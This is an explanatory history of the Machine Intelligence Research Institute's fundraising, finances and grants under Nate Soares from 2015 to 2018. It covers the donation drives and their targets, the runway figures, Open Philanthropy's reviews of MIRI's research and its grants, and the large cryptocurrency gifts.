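# MIRI's fundraising, growth and finances under Nate Soares, 2015 to 2021

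## MIRI's finances in 2015 and Soares's first fundraisers, 2015 and 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems more intelligent than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2015 it mostly did mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, which is known as agent foundations. MIRI has little to sell, and gifts and grants made up over 95% of its income that year.

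Nate Soares became MIRI's executive director on June 1, 2015, after a little over a year as a research fellow there. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) wrote that he went to his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and got a job offer soon after. His predecessor, Luke Muehlhauser, was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Muehlhauser (2015) reported in *June 2015 Newsletter* that the board backed Soares unanimously. Soares named growing the three-person research team as one of his top priorities.

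### Where the money came from before 2015

From 2006 to 2012, MIRI ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on AI, and got part of its income from ticket sales. In December 2012 it sold the conference and the Singularity Institute name to Singularity University, a California educational organisation (Singularity University, 2012). Muehlhauser said at the time that the proceeds would help MIRI's technical research grow. The buyer's payments continued until 2015.

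Without ticket income, MIRI depended on donors, and heavily on a few of them. MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) lists the gifts for the twelve months from March 2013. Jed McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment network and the Mt. Gox bitcoin exchange, gave XRP, Ripple's cryptocurrency, worth $525,000 on the day of the gift. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $100,000. These three supplied more than half of the year's total. All other individuals together, with their employers' matching money, gave $690,000. MIRI received no grants apart from free advertising from Google.

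McCaleb's gift, valued on the day it was made, was the largest in MIRI's history. MIRI (2014) expected the gift and a successful winter drive to pay for the start of a full-time research team. The price of XRP rose soon afterwards, and by late March 2014 MIRI had sold about a quarter of the holding for some $227,000, well above a quarter of the original valuation. Muehlhauser then set what he called a stretch goal of raising $1.7 million in the following twelve months. MIRI's total revenue for the calendar year 2014 was $1.13 million.

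### Reserves, runway and Form 990

A charity's reserves are the money it has in hand for later years. Its runway is how long those reserves would last at planned spending, so a charity with $2 million in reserves and a $1 million annual budget has two years of runway. Runway shrinks when reserves fall or when the budget grows, for example because the charity hires more staff.

Outsiders can check most of this on Form 990, the yearly public tax filing of a US charity, which gives its income, expenses, top salaries and net assets (what it owns minus what it owes). The news organisation ProPublica publishes the figures, and ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has these for the years around Soares's appointment:

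| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1,127,845 | $947,787 | $180,058 | $2,186,119 |
| 2015 | $1,659,357 | $1,652,563 | $6,794 | $2,256,838 |
| 2016 | $2,358,852 | $1,764,736 | $594,116 | $3,103,359 |

Net assets rose by more than the surplus in each of these years. A likely reason is that gains on investments a charity hasn't sold count toward its net assets but not its revenue.

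In 2015 expenses rose by 74% and revenue by 47%, and MIRI spent almost exactly what it took in. Its net assets of $2.26 million would have covered about sixteen months of spending at that year's rate. MIRI's own estimate, as of January 1, 2016, was twelve months. MIRI was planning on a bigger budget, and it probably left out money that donors had earmarked for particular projects.

### The end of the summer match

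MIRI usually held two drives a year. The summer one was a matching fundraiser, in which large donors promise to add to what other people give, up to a cap. In the summer of 2014, Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall put up $200,000 to match gifts dollar for dollar, and 116 donors gave enough to claim all of it (MIRI 2014). Evans chaired MIRI's board, and Tallinn had given $100,000 the year before. It seems unlikely that either would have kept the money if the small donors had not given.

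The charity evaluator GiveWell had criticized donation matching in its 2011 piece *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving*. It used the term "illusory matching" for offers in which a big donor who was going to give anyway restructures the gift so that the charity can tell other donors they can double theirs. GiveWell allowed that some matches are real, since a funder may pay part of a fixed sum only if others cover the rest, or may hold money back to influence where others give. But it thought most were illusory, and it declined to run one because doing so would have felt dishonest. Guy Srinivasan, who had put up matching money for one of MIRI's own drives, replied that he had made his offer real by declaring that he would spend any unmatched part of the pledge on partying. GiveWell answered that this sounded like extortion.

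Ben Kuhn, a writer on effective altruism (a movement that aims to do the most good with one's time and money), examined whether donation matching raises more money. He found seven field experiments, several with serious flaws. The three he trusted most pointed to revenue gains of 20% to 50%, less than the doubling people commonly guess. His overall estimate was around 20%, with high uncertainty. In one of the three, a mailing to 50,000 past donors to a liberal political group, a matching offer made people about 22% more likely to give, but a three-to-one match did not clearly work better than a one-to-one match.

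MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, published on July 1, 2015, cited both GiveWell and Kuhn as sceptics of matching and announced that the summer drive would have no match. It conceded the sceptics' central point, that most of MIRI's large donors were happy to give regardless. It added that matching draws attention to the bargain between small and large donors and away from what the money would pay for. Kuhn's evidence did not really show that matching fails, and his estimate implied that MIRI would raise less without it. MIRI's summer drives had averaged about $340,000 over five years, according to its *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), so a 20% effect would have been worth something like $60,000. But most of his experiments were mailings by charities unlike MIRI, whose donors mostly came to it through long online essays and would be quicker than most to see through a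 match.

### Five targets

MIRI replaced the donation match with five funding targets and described what it would do if donations reached each one. It invited donors to decide "how quickly we develop as an organization" (MIRI 2015).

| Funding target | What MIRI would do | Runway |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | Continue all current work and hire one to three researchers beyond the five already planned | Twelve months |
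| $500,000 | Grow to about ten core researchers and start side projects, such as hiring one or two type theorists | Twelve months |
| $1.5 million | Hire someone to recruit top mathematicians worldwide, make better job offers, and grow as fast as is sustainable | Twelve months |
| $3 million | Strengthen basic operations, and hold specialised conferences and programming tournaments | Begins to lengthen |
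| $6 million | Build a second research team with a different approach to AI alignment | Not stated |

MIRI planned to hire as donations came in while keeping a year's spending in reserve. None of the first $1.5 million was meant to extend that reserve, and MIRI would start building a larger one only at $3 million. This is an aggressive way to run a charity that depends on a few hundred donors, because it has to pay salaries every year and the next summer's fundraiser might bring in less.

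MIRI's plans were most concrete for the lowest fundraising targets. *Targets 1 and 2* (2015) explained that earlier gifts and grants already covered a team of five with about a year of runway, and that $250,000 would bring the team to between six and eight. It also detailed the project in type theory, a field between mathematics and computer science that underlies some of the programs used to check proofs. MIRI wanted tools for writing programs that manipulate and check other programs in the same language, so that it could study self-referential reasoning in working code as well as on a whiteboard. If it raised $500,000, MIRI also planned to start a visiting scholar programme and pay professors' summer salaries.

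MIRI's plans for its top target, $6 million, were much less detailed, and the figure was more an ambition than a budget. In the comments on *MIRI's 2015 Summer Fundraiser!* (2015), which Soares posted to the forum LessWrong under the name So8res, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what the second team would work on. Soares replied that MIRI had several candidates but had not chosen one. It might take up Paul Christiano's idea of reducing the alignment problem to reliable predictions about human behaviour, or choose projects that would appeal to working AI and security professionals. He asked Wei Dai which approaches looked most promising.

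### The argument for giving now

Soares made the case for urgency in MIRI's *Why Now Matters*, posted a few days into the drive. He wrote that he would very likely take $10 million today over $20 million in five years. By that standard, a donor who waited five years to give would have to earn about 15% a year on the money to break even.

He had two reasons. He thought there was a decent chance that very large funders would enter the field within five years, and named the US National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA as early signs. Once they arrived, an extra dollar from an individual would matter less. He also thought that growth was worth more early on. Researchers had not yet agreed on how to study the long-term effects of AI, and a group that was already large in 2015 could help set the agenda, while one that began to expand in 2018 might be too late. He acknowledged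 that the big money might never come, or might go to the wrong places, as he thought had happened with nanotechnology.

Readers replied that some big money had already come. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, to fund research on AI safety, and the institute had just awarded MIRI $299,310. In the comments on *MIRI fundraiser why now matters*, the LessWrong copy of the post, one reader asked whether MIRI was getting a significant chunk of Musk's money and, if so, why the post left it out. In the same reader's summary, MIRI had enough money to run and to grow, but not enough "to grow even faster", and was calling that a need.

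MIRI replied that Soares had not used the word "need" but that the summary was otherwise right. The grant was also smaller than it sounded, since $49,310 of it was for AI Impacts, a separate forecasting project, and the remaining $250,000 was for three years of MIRI's own research. That is about $83,000 a year, or 5% of what MIRI spent in 2015. (MIRI researchers were also to collaborate on two other grants from the same programme, held by Owain Evans at Oxford and Ramana Kumar at Cambridge.) Musk had therefore not already paid for MIRI's expansion, but the reader's main point was still correct, because the appeal was for speed. The value of that appeal depended on whether Soares was right about the next few years.

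Another commenter, who had given $100 the week before, raised a problem the post had not addressed. The donor could not judge the quality of MIRI's research and would feel more confident once mainstream AI researchers were more involved with it, but by Soares's argument, a donation would do less good by then.

### What the summer drive brought in

The drive ended on August 31, 2015, after raising $631,957 from 263 donors, according to Soares (2015) in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*. It was the largest in MIRI's history, beating the previous record by more than $200,000. The average gift was about $2,400. People on LessWrong reported giving from $10 to $25,000, and MIRI received many more donations between $5,000 and $50,000 than in earlier years. The donors who would normally have provided matching funds gave directly to the drive. But one supporter, who had already given about $15,000, offered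 to match five gifts of exactly $1,001 with money they would not otherwise have donated, and five people accepted.

The total passed the $250,000 target with four weeks to go and the $500,000 target before the last week, but fell far short of $1.5 million. Nobody can separate the effect of the new format from that of the growing public interest in AI risk. The twelve months before the drive had brought Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Musk's donation and a wave of press attention to the subject.

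MIRI hired more slowly than it raised money. Before the drive, its research team was Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire. Jessica Taylor, recruited before the drive opened, started on August 1. On the last day of the drive, MIRI (2015) announced three more researchers: Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had worked as an algorithmic trader; Scott Garrabrant, who was finishing a doctorate at UCLA; and Mihály Bárász, a former Google engineer. Bárász then put off the move until 2016. The type theory project began with an intern, Jack Gallagher. MIRI started 2016 with six full-time researchers, twice as many as before the drive but well short of the ten planned under the $500,000 target.

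In a public question session on June 11, ten days into the job, Soares said that MIRI was short of talent more than money, but that he expected a few hires to reverse that by the end of the year.

### Winter 2015 and a larger budget

MIRI ran a second drive in December 2015, again with several targets and no matching funds of its own. It had by then budgeted $1,825,000 for 2016. This included $700,000 for existing research staff and contractors, $150,000 for new ones, $475,000 for administrative staff, $250,000 for workshops and other research events, and $250,000 for rent and other business costs. The lowest target, $150,000, would keep MIRI's runway at its current length early in 2016. At $450,000, MIRI would feel much more confident that it could sustain its growth. The drive raised $351,298 from 175 donors, which was above the $250,000 average for a winter drive but about $100,000 short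 of the $450,000 target.

In January 2016 MIRI estimated that it had received about $1.3 million in grants and contributions in 2015, but it later reported contributions of $1.58 million on its Form 990. Most of the difference seems to come from gifts made outside the two fundraisers, which MIRI first put at about $150,000 and later at $467,000. MIRI's plan to expand to about ten full-time researchers would require close to $2 million a year by mid-2017, more than it had ever raised in a year.

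### The 2016 drive

In 2016 MIRI tried holding one fundraiser, from September 16 to October 31, instead of its usual two, partly to spend less staff time on fundraising. It began the fundraiser with about fourteen months of runway, based on an expected 2017 budget of $2 million to $2.2 million. The basic target was $750,000. With $1 million, MIRI would take more risks in hiring, and with $1.25 million it could grow faster than planned while keeping at least a year's runway. Soares had said in advance that MIRI was not certain to reach the basic target, because a few regular donors were giving less than usual.

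The drive started slowly, and donors nearly doubled the total in the final week. MIRI first counted $589,316 from 247 donors and later corrected this to $589,248 from 251. It was MIRI's second-largest drive up to then, but it fell about $160,000 short of its target.

In MIRI's *Post-fundraiser update* (2016), dated November 11, Soares offered two explanations. People who usually gave in winter might be waiting until December, or support might be declining. MIRI's donor records weakly supported the first explanation, but he did not think they were conclusive. Revenue for the year so far was $1.73 million, including a $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy that had come with sharp criticism of MIRI's research. Soares warned that this would not cover MIRI's expenses for 2016, much less those for 2017.

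He also explained why a $160,000 gap mattered when MIRI had more than a year's money in hand. MIRI wanted to give several promising researchers three-month trials but could not afford all of them, and an extra $75,000 a year would probably allow one more trial over the next eighteen months. The gap was also a test of how steady the donors were. If they filled it by the end of the year, MIRI could treat its income as reliable and quickly spend new donations on salaries. Otherwise, it would have to save up more months of expenses before hiring many people.

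MIRI held no formal winter campaign. It put a progress bar for the $160,000 shortfall on its website and asked people to keep giving. On December 22 it announced that November and December donors had closed the gap, so it seems that donors had delayed giving rather than stopped.

The year ended far better than the November warning suggested. MIRI reported revenue of $2.36 million for 2016, so roughly $630,000 arrived in the last seven weeks. Expenses were $1.76 million, close to Soares's September forecast of $1.75 million. They were below the original budget of $1.825 million because MIRI had taken on fewer new researchers than planned. Even without Open Philanthropy's $500,000, revenue would have exceeded expenses by about $94,000. Pay for staff other than the top officers had risen from $253,532 in 2014 to $641,934. Soares earned $70,000 and Yudkowsky $122,490.

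Net assets reached $3.10 million, enough for about seventeen to nineteen months at MIRI's expected 2017 budget and close to the eighteen-month runway it later adopted as a rule. In 2015, MIRI had planned to hold only twelve months in reserve and spend the rest on researchers, but in September 2016 it still employed just seven technical research staff, one of them an assistant.

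## Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI and its grants, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $14.6 million in general support, which MIRI could spend on any of its work. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It began as a joint project of their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, and was renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, had published a critique of MIRI in 2012 and had debated with MIRI's staff ever since. Those conversations were partly why Open Philanthropy took up AI risk as a cause.

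### How the 2016 review worked

MIRI worked outside academia on problems that often fit no established subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy still tried to evaluate it. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results of the previous eighteen months, and MIRI sent five. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favored work by newer staff, since a funder wants to know what the next few hires are likely to produce.

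All five belonged to agent foundations, and four were about logical uncertainty, which is the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. Nobody has computed the 10^100th digit of pi, for example. It seems reasonable to give a probability of about 1/10 to its being a 7, but standard probability theory allows only 0 or 1, because the answer already follows from the definition of pi. The five results were:

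- "Inductive Coherence", which gives a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1.
- "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", which gives a way to learn from patterns in the results of earlier computations, even when those results arrive very late.
- "Optimal Predictors", an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
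- Logical induction, a result that grew out of "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" and that MIRI had not yet written up.
- "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", which is about software that has to reason about software much like itself. HOL is a formal logic in which computers can check proofs.

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions on the same papers. MIRI wanted logical induction kept confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and why it should make AI safer. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey,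 Karnofsky and the advisors met for a full day to compare impressions.

### What the reviewers thought

The advisors generally did not believe that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing AI risks. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy called its own view of the research's relevance particularly tentative.

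Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up the advisors' discussion by comparing the five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would do substantially better. The comparison is harsh for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the five results were only a sample of its work.

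The reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) varied widely from paper to paper. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper called it exceptionally well written and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project right away. One outside reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two, and another found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" complained that its algorithm would be impossibly slow and wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

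One advisor called the HOL paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but in the same review rated it less promising than usual for AI safety. The advisor expected real AI systems to rely on rules of thumb rather than prove theorems, and so doubted they would run into the problem the paper addressed. The other advisor who read it thought it about as promising as most proposals in the field.

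### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict how they would turn out. The predictions are in an appendix to Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. For the outside reviewers they were:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was impressed |
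| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% | 57% | 8% | Both were critical, and one found gaps in a proof |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, counting the advisors' |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favorable review |

MIRI had also warned Open Philanthropy that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If that was true, the lukewarm reviews were weak evidence about the quality of the research. But the HOL paper is evidence against MIRI's warning, because it got a good outside review after Soares had given it only a 10% chance of one. At least in a field with settled standards, an outsider could recognize strong work by MIRI from the paper alone.

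Soares was also wrong about the proofs. He had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect. A reviewer found gaps in the proof but suspected that they could be fixed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, then posted clarifications. The reviewer had also suggested a simpler standard algorithm, and Soares replied that the paper contains an example built to show that this algorithm fails.

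He agreed that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling on its own. He thought the interesting discovery was that the simplest methods for respecting logic and for learning from patterns did not work together. Trying to combine them had led to logical induction, which MIRI considered much more important. When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) said this progress made it more confident than the outside reviewers, who had not seen the result, that the earlier papers had been steps in the right direction. Soares had also put forward a paper on a problem in game theory and gave it a better than 40% chance of a good review, but it was not one of the five.

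Soares thought two disagreements explained most of the gap between MIRI and the advisors. He was more pessimistic than they were about making smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also gave basic research a better chance than they did of changing what kind of advanced AI people build first.

One advisor's example of good safety research was a recent fix for a common learning algorithm that systematically overestimated how well things would go. Soares replied that such work was valuable but that he expected mainstream researchers to do it anyway, so MIRI could add more by working on problems they would neglect. This is a good argument for choosing unusual problems in general, but it does not help a donor tell whether MIRI had chosen the right ones. Soares admitted that the mathematical intuitions behind MIRI's choices were very hard to pass on.

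### Why Open Philanthropy gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. The top figure, probably promised for two years, would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against that amount mainly because it had doubts about MIRI's research. It settled on $500,000 for one year, partly to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI but did not want to endorse it to the point of meeting all its needs.

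Most of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the five results. MIRI had written in depth about how to give AI the right goals as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that this deserved some support. Funding MIRI would also bring more people and a wider range of ideas into a very small field. Some of its staff had begun a second research agenda, closer to mainstream machine learning, that might turn out better. MIRI's senior staff had also put a lot of time into the review, and Open Philanthropy thought they should get something for it.

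Besides its reservations about the research, Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the risks. It also worried that MIRI had very little hands-on experience with machine learning.

There was a strong chance that Open Philanthropy would renew the grant after one year, and it planned a deeper reassessment after two. To pass the reassessment, MIRI would probably need a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for its research, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new positive impact.

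MIRI published the news on September 6, 2016, ten days before it opened that year's fundraiser. The criticism may be one reason the fundraiser fell short of its target.

### How much money would be enough

During the investigation, Soares told Open Philanthropy that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising once MIRI had a yearly budget of $3 million to $4 million and enough in reserve to last two years. That budget would cover nine core researchers, four to eight supporting researchers, and staff for operations, fundraising and security. MIRI would put any additional money into prizes for solving open technical problems in AI safety, and it said it would like to spend $5 million on them.

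At the time, MIRI had a budget of about $2 million and reserves of $2.4 million to $2.6 million. Two years of reserves at the higher budget would be $6 million to $8 million, so even with the full $1.5 million a year, MIRI would have needed some time to save that much. The statement is useful mostly because it shows the most MIRI thought it could spend on its own research.

### The 2017 grant and the half-of-budget rule

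In October 2017, well before the planned two-year reassessment, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. That came to $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the 2016 grant.

The main reason, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017), was one very positive review of the logical induction paper. The unnamed reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement of its approach.

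On balance, its advisors' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy doubtful that MIRI's research was valuable. But it saw a more robust case than before that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A funder that looks for rare big successes can reasonably fund research with such a chance. Even so, a single favorable review is weak support for tripling a grant's term and more than doubling its yearly amount, and Open Philanthropy said it would not have made a comparable grant to just any lab on that basis.

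Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* explained that $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend annually from 2018 to 2020, which puts the estimate at $2.5 million. The grant was conditional on MIRI being able to raise the other half elsewhere. Open Philanthropy usually avoids paying more than half of an organization's costs, because a group that relies too heavily on one funder is in trouble if that funder leaves.

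The rule also meant that gifts from other donors could lead Open Philanthropy to give more. It was open to increasing its funding if MIRI could usefully spend more, if the extra spending seemed valuable enough, and if other donors gave enough to keep Open Philanthropy's share at or below half. This was a little like the donation matching that MIRI had given up in 2015, except that the large funder would not necessarily have given the money anyway.

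### The grants of 2019 and 2020

The 2017 grant helped pay for a hiring drive, and Open Philanthropy added to it twice:

| Award date | Amount | Term | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | A middle course between nothing and $1.5 million a year |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Half of MIRI's conservative spending estimate |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |
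| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Average of a committee's votes |

Open Philanthropy also made two smaller grants for particular projects. It gave MIRI $150,000 for a program that paid programmers and other technical people to spend three to six months moving into AI safety. It also gave $100,000 over two years, through MIRI, to the forecasting project AI Impacts.

The 2019 grant was in addition to the 2017 one. The figure in the table includes money that Open Philanthropy added in November 2019, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). Open Philanthropy saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI as much the same as before, and a committee had decided the amount.

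Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the committee worked. Its members, a mix of staff and trusted outside advisors, read material from the grantees and met to discuss it. Each member then voted on how to divide a fixed budget among several organizations, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the votes. Open Philanthropy started the experiment because it had found it hard to settle on the right amounts and felt it was not vetting or overseeing these grantees as well as it should. It added that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. It disbanded the committee in February 2022.

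The 2020 grant was the largest MIRI had received. Together with the roughly $1.06 million still to come from the 2019 grant, it gave MIRI about $8.76 million over two years, or $4.38 million a year. MIRI estimated that this was roughly 60% of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, so it must have expected to spend about $7.3 million a year. Soares had said in 2016 that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising at a budget of about half that amount.

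The grant also covered more than half of MIRI's predicted budget, probably because $1.46 million of it was supposed to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy had announced a partnership with Delo, who planned to provide around $5 million a year at first for it to give away. Excluding Delo's share, Open Philanthropy's main funders would have paid about $3.65 million a year, almost exactly half of that budget.

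Open Philanthropy ended its partnership with Delo after prosecutors charged him, and said that Moskovitz and Tuna had paid for all the grants he was meant to help fund. MIRI still got the full $7.7 million, but it now depended on the couple for about 60% of its predicted budget. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) still lists $6,243,750, the amount without Delo's share.

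### Did the grants outgrow the case for them?

Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI grew almost ninefold, from $500,000 in 2016 to $4.38 million in 2020. Its published reasons for the support changed only once, in 2017. Open Philanthropy published a few sentences about each of the 2019 and 2020 grants, and in 2020 it again wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as it had before.

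Part of the growth in Open Philanthropy's grants followed from MIRI's own growth. MIRI's budget rose from about $2 million to a predicted $7.3 million, and a funder that pays half of a budget will pay more as the budget grows, even if its opinion stays the same. But Open Philanthropy's share of the budget also rose, from about a quarter to 60%, and a rule about shares does not determine how big the budget should be. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had said it would pay for further growth only if it believed the extra spending was valuable enough. It never publicly explained why it came to believe this.

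When Open Philanthropy planned its reassessment in 2016, it wanted a case for MIRI's research that was easier to evaluate. By 2019, though, MIRI was keeping most of its newer research unpublished, which made it harder for outsiders to evaluate. The committee may have had good private reasons, since it read material that MIRI had not made public. But other donors could not check those reasons, and Open Philanthropy had warned them not to assume that its investigations were thorough.

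## Cryptocurrency gifts and the plan to double the research staff, 2017 to 2019

MIRI took in $5.9 million in 2017, two and a half times as much as in 2016. The first payment from Open Philanthropy's October grant was $1.25 million of this. Cryptocurrency gifts added up to more than that payment, making up 42% of the year's contributions by MIRI's count.

### The 2017 gifts

On May 30, 2017, an anonymous investor in Ethereum, a computer network whose currency is called ether, gave MIRI $1.01 million. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) describes the gift as a surprise. It was nearly twice the size of the previous record, Jed McCaleb's gift of XRP.

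MIRI then held a fundraiser in December, with a top target of $1.25 million, and raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors. About 66% of this arrived in cryptocurrency, mostly bitcoin and ether. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's inventor and co-founder, gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of the month. Christian Calderon gave $367,575, and three professional poker players, Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley, gave $300,000 by matching other donors' gifts. These contributions, all listed by MIRI, made up 57% of the total. Without them MIRI would have raised about $1.07 million, well above the $589,248 it raised in its 2016 fundraiser.

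MIRI had stopped offering its own donation match in 2015, partly because its large donors would have given anyway. That objection applied less to the poker players' offer. They were matching gifts to MIRI and nine other organizations, so a donor's choice of charity could affect where the players' money went. But MIRI reached its $300,000 cap within two weeks, and the players did not match later gifts to it.

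The timing was lucky. Cryptocurrency prices were at a high in December 2017, and MIRI later described its income that year as an outlier.

### The plan to hire ten researchers

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote the 2017, 2018 and 2019 fundraising appeals, including their budget forecasts. Soares had made the case to donors himself in 2015 and 2016. He now wrote mainly about research, and Bourgon quoted him on it in the 2019 appeal.

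In the first of these appeals, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. That year it had begun a new kind of research that involved building software to test its ideas. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its work only by hiring a rather unusual type of mathematician. Engineers were easier to find. The first two were Jesse Liptrap, who had spent four years at Google, and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at the search startup Quixey.

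In 2016 Soares had expected MIRI's spending to level off at $3 million to $4 million a year, and MIRI had pictured a research staff of 13 to 17 at that size. Under the new plan, MIRI expected to pass that level and did not foresee running out of important work for good researchers and engineers. If hiring went as planned, it would spend $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

With a larger payroll, MIRI wanted a longer runway, so it raised its standard from twelve months to eighteen, which greatly affected its fundraising targets. It expected its existing reserves and the next payment from Open Philanthropy to leave it with about nine months of runway at the start of 2019. Covering the other nine months would take about $2.6 million at an annual budget of $3.5 million. MIRI assumed that a third of its donations over the following year or so would come during the fundraiser, and a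 third of that amount is close to its middle target of $850,000. The basic target, $625,000, would pay for growth in 2018 but probably not in 2019. The top target would let MIRI hire about twice as fast or pay higher salaries.

Bourgon wrote in the appeal that because MIRI's reserves were stronger than in the past, it might be "a better year than usual" for long-time supporters to fund other projects, though he knew of no better use for an extra dollar than MIRI. By the end of December, MIRI's net assets had reached $7.6 million, more than two and a half years of spending at the 2018 forecast, which strengthened the case for giving elsewhere.

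### How MIRI used the surplus

MIRI responded to the extra money by spending faster. It reported spending just over $3.75 million in 2018, about a third more than Bourgon had forecast.

The largest part paid for recruiting. MIRI ran workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Each workshop lasted four and a half days, and MIRI covered all the participants' expenses. The eight workshops in 2018 produced one full-time hire, four interns and about ten people with good prospects of joining within a year. MIRI also spent about $170,000 on nine research interns, some of whom could have earned high wages as engineers elsewhere.

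MIRI spent about $300,000 on a new office. It had to start renting the best space available in November 2018, two months before it could move in, and had to rebuild the open layout. Bourgon thought MIRI would almost certainly have ended up somewhere much worse with the original budget.

MIRI also raised pay. Some staff had asked for low salaries to keep costs down, a practice Bourgon thought no longer made sense for an organization of its size. The most expensive hire was Edward Kmett, a well-known developer of Haskell, the programming language MIRI used for much of its new research code. Kmett earned $428,513 in 2019, according to ProPublica, more than three times as much as Soares, whose salary had risen from $70,000 in 2017 to $128,290.

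### The 2018 fundraiser

MIRI received more large gifts in 2018. That summer, MIRI (2018) announced that a second anonymous Ethereum investor, based in Canada, had given $1.02 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations for work on humanity's long-run prospects, gave $489,000, mainly to make MIRI's staff and organization more productive. The fund's departing administrator, Nick Beckstead, recommended the grant. He had also led Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI.

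By November 25, MIRI had raised about $4.3 million for the year. For its winter appeal, MIRI (2018) used a simple rule: raise enough each year to pay for the next. Bourgon expected ordinary spending of $4.8 million in 2019, or $5.5 million if MIRI grew as fast as he thought likely. Subtracting what it had already raised gave the two targets:

- $4.8 million − $4.3 million = $500,000
- $5.5 million − $4.3 million = $1.2 million

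These figures did not include the cost of moving to new offices, which was hard to predict. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from not knowing how many people MIRI would hire.

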